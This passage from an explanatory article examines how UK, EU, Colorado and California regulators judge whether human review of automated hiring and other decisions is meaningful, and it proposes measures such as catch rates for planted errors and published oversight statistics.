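The ICO asks whether a person had real power to change the decision before it took effect. Employers told it that hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand, but they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on those scores when there were many applications. The ICO also rejected the idea that helping to configure the program counts as meaningful involvement, because that work is finished long before anyone applies.

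An employer can now either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in every decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and give candidates the legal safeguards that follow. The second option is sometimes more honest, because an employer with 10,000 applicants for a few posts may be unable to review them all, and hurriedly clicking to approve each rejection would only disguise that.

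The ICO's *Human review*, a page of its audit guidance, tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and check that outside contractors carry out reviews as directed. It also suggests testing the review process on a sample of decisions.

The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" as an optional measure, similar to planting errors. In this test, the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information if the reviewer disagrees with the AI. Read literally, this tests whether a reviewer who has correctly objected will drop her objection under pressure. The organisation would need a separate test to find out whether she notices errors in the first place.

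#### The European Union

The EDPS's paper offers practical advice rather than legal interpretation. It recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers rely on the system's output, whether they have enough time and information, and whether their employer encourages them to challenge the output. It treats the 95% agreement between Spanish police and VioGén as a reason to ask questions, not as conclusive evidence.

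Two of its recommendations go further than the British guidance. The first is that an organisation should presume a system is operating by itself if people rely heavily on that system's recommendations, and should build safeguards accordingly. The second is to have standard measures of whether human involvement detects and corrects errors, for which a catch rate would be an obvious candidate.

#### Colorado

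Colorado has turned a similar presumption into a rule. Its 2026 law on automated decisions applies only to software used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The law covers areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. An employer could try to avoid the law by arguing that a person made the decision and the software had no real influence.

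The Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make this argument harder. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. If software ranks, scores or classifies a person, or makes a recommendation about them, and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding, Colorado presumes that it influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided, including that she

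- carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the law's term for automated decision-making technology);
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct her own review, and expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the software's output can also help.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. Colorado still presumes that the score mattered, but the employer can probably rebut this presumption if it has evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

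These are good questions, and the railway company could answer most of them from its logs. But a reviewer with time, authority, expertise and plenty of other information could still approve 87% of wrong recommendations. An employer could also produce evidence of inconsistent decisions by overriding a few recommendations at random.

Before the Attorney General published a draft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the test should be whether a person has the practical ability and authority to override the software, "not whether they routinely do so". Frequent agreement proves little, but a reviewer who never overrides the software when it is wrong provides no protection. Testing reviewers with planted errors would address both concerns. If they caught most of the errors, their employer would have good evidence against a charge of rubber-stamping, even if they rarely overrode real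 recommendations.

California's rules and Colorado's law both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*). According to the law firm Littler, an employer can take a tool outside California's rules if the person deciding knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. These conditions also include no measure of whether the person catches mistakes.

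Colorado's rules may go untested in practice for some time. In early December they were adopted but not yet final, according to Staney, and a court order had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies will have 60 days to correct a violation.

### What outsiders can find out

People without access to the logs can start with staffing. If a company receives 600,000 applications a year and has five recruiters who each work 1,600 hours a year, the recruiters have at most 48 seconds per application, even if they do nothing else. Job advertisements, annual reports and former employees can supply rough figures.

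Applicants can also compare when they received their rejections. A rejection that arrives at three in the morning, four minutes after the application, almost certainly had no human reviewer. Hundreds of rejections sent at the same time suggest batch approval, though the company may have reviewed them one by one and then sent them together. A company that wants to avoid suspicion can hold its emails until office hours, so a plausible time doesn't show that a person reviewed the application.

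Notices to the people affected may soon be more useful. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft the Attorney General's office published in August, would require a company to explain how the software and any human reviewers contributed to an adverse decision. In one example, a tenant learns that an automated score helped set the deposit and that an employee reviewed the score and the information behind it. The tenant could then ask what the employee had looked at, though a company could give the same explanation whether the review took ten minutes or two seconds.

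Under the adopted rules, Staney reports, a rejected candidate can also ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days and in which AI "may not assist". Because people who appeal are not usually typical of everyone rejected, a trade union could draw 200 rejected members at random and help all of them request a review. If 30 of the rejections were reversed, about 15% of its members' rejections were probably wrong, or between 11% and 21% allowing for chance. This estimate assumes that the reviews are correct, but a reviewer who knows the first decision may be reluctant to contradict a colleague. The union still couldn't calculate a catch rate, because it wouldn't know how many wrong rejections the recruiters had stopped.

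A business that pays a contractor to review AI output can test that review more easily than a member of the public can. It can reserve the right in the contract to submit cases with known answers, then count how many errors the contractor catches.

People outside the organisation can ask it for five numbers: how many recommendations its software made, how many of them its reviewers overrode, how many approvals a second person checked blind, how many of those approvals were wrong, and how many planted errors reviewers caught. The organisation could publish all five without revealing anyone's personal data or how its software works. The EDPS cites researcher Johann Laux's proposal that institutions publish the results of their tests of human oversight. If an organisation won't provide the numbers, a reporter can ask its reviewers whether they have ever been tested.
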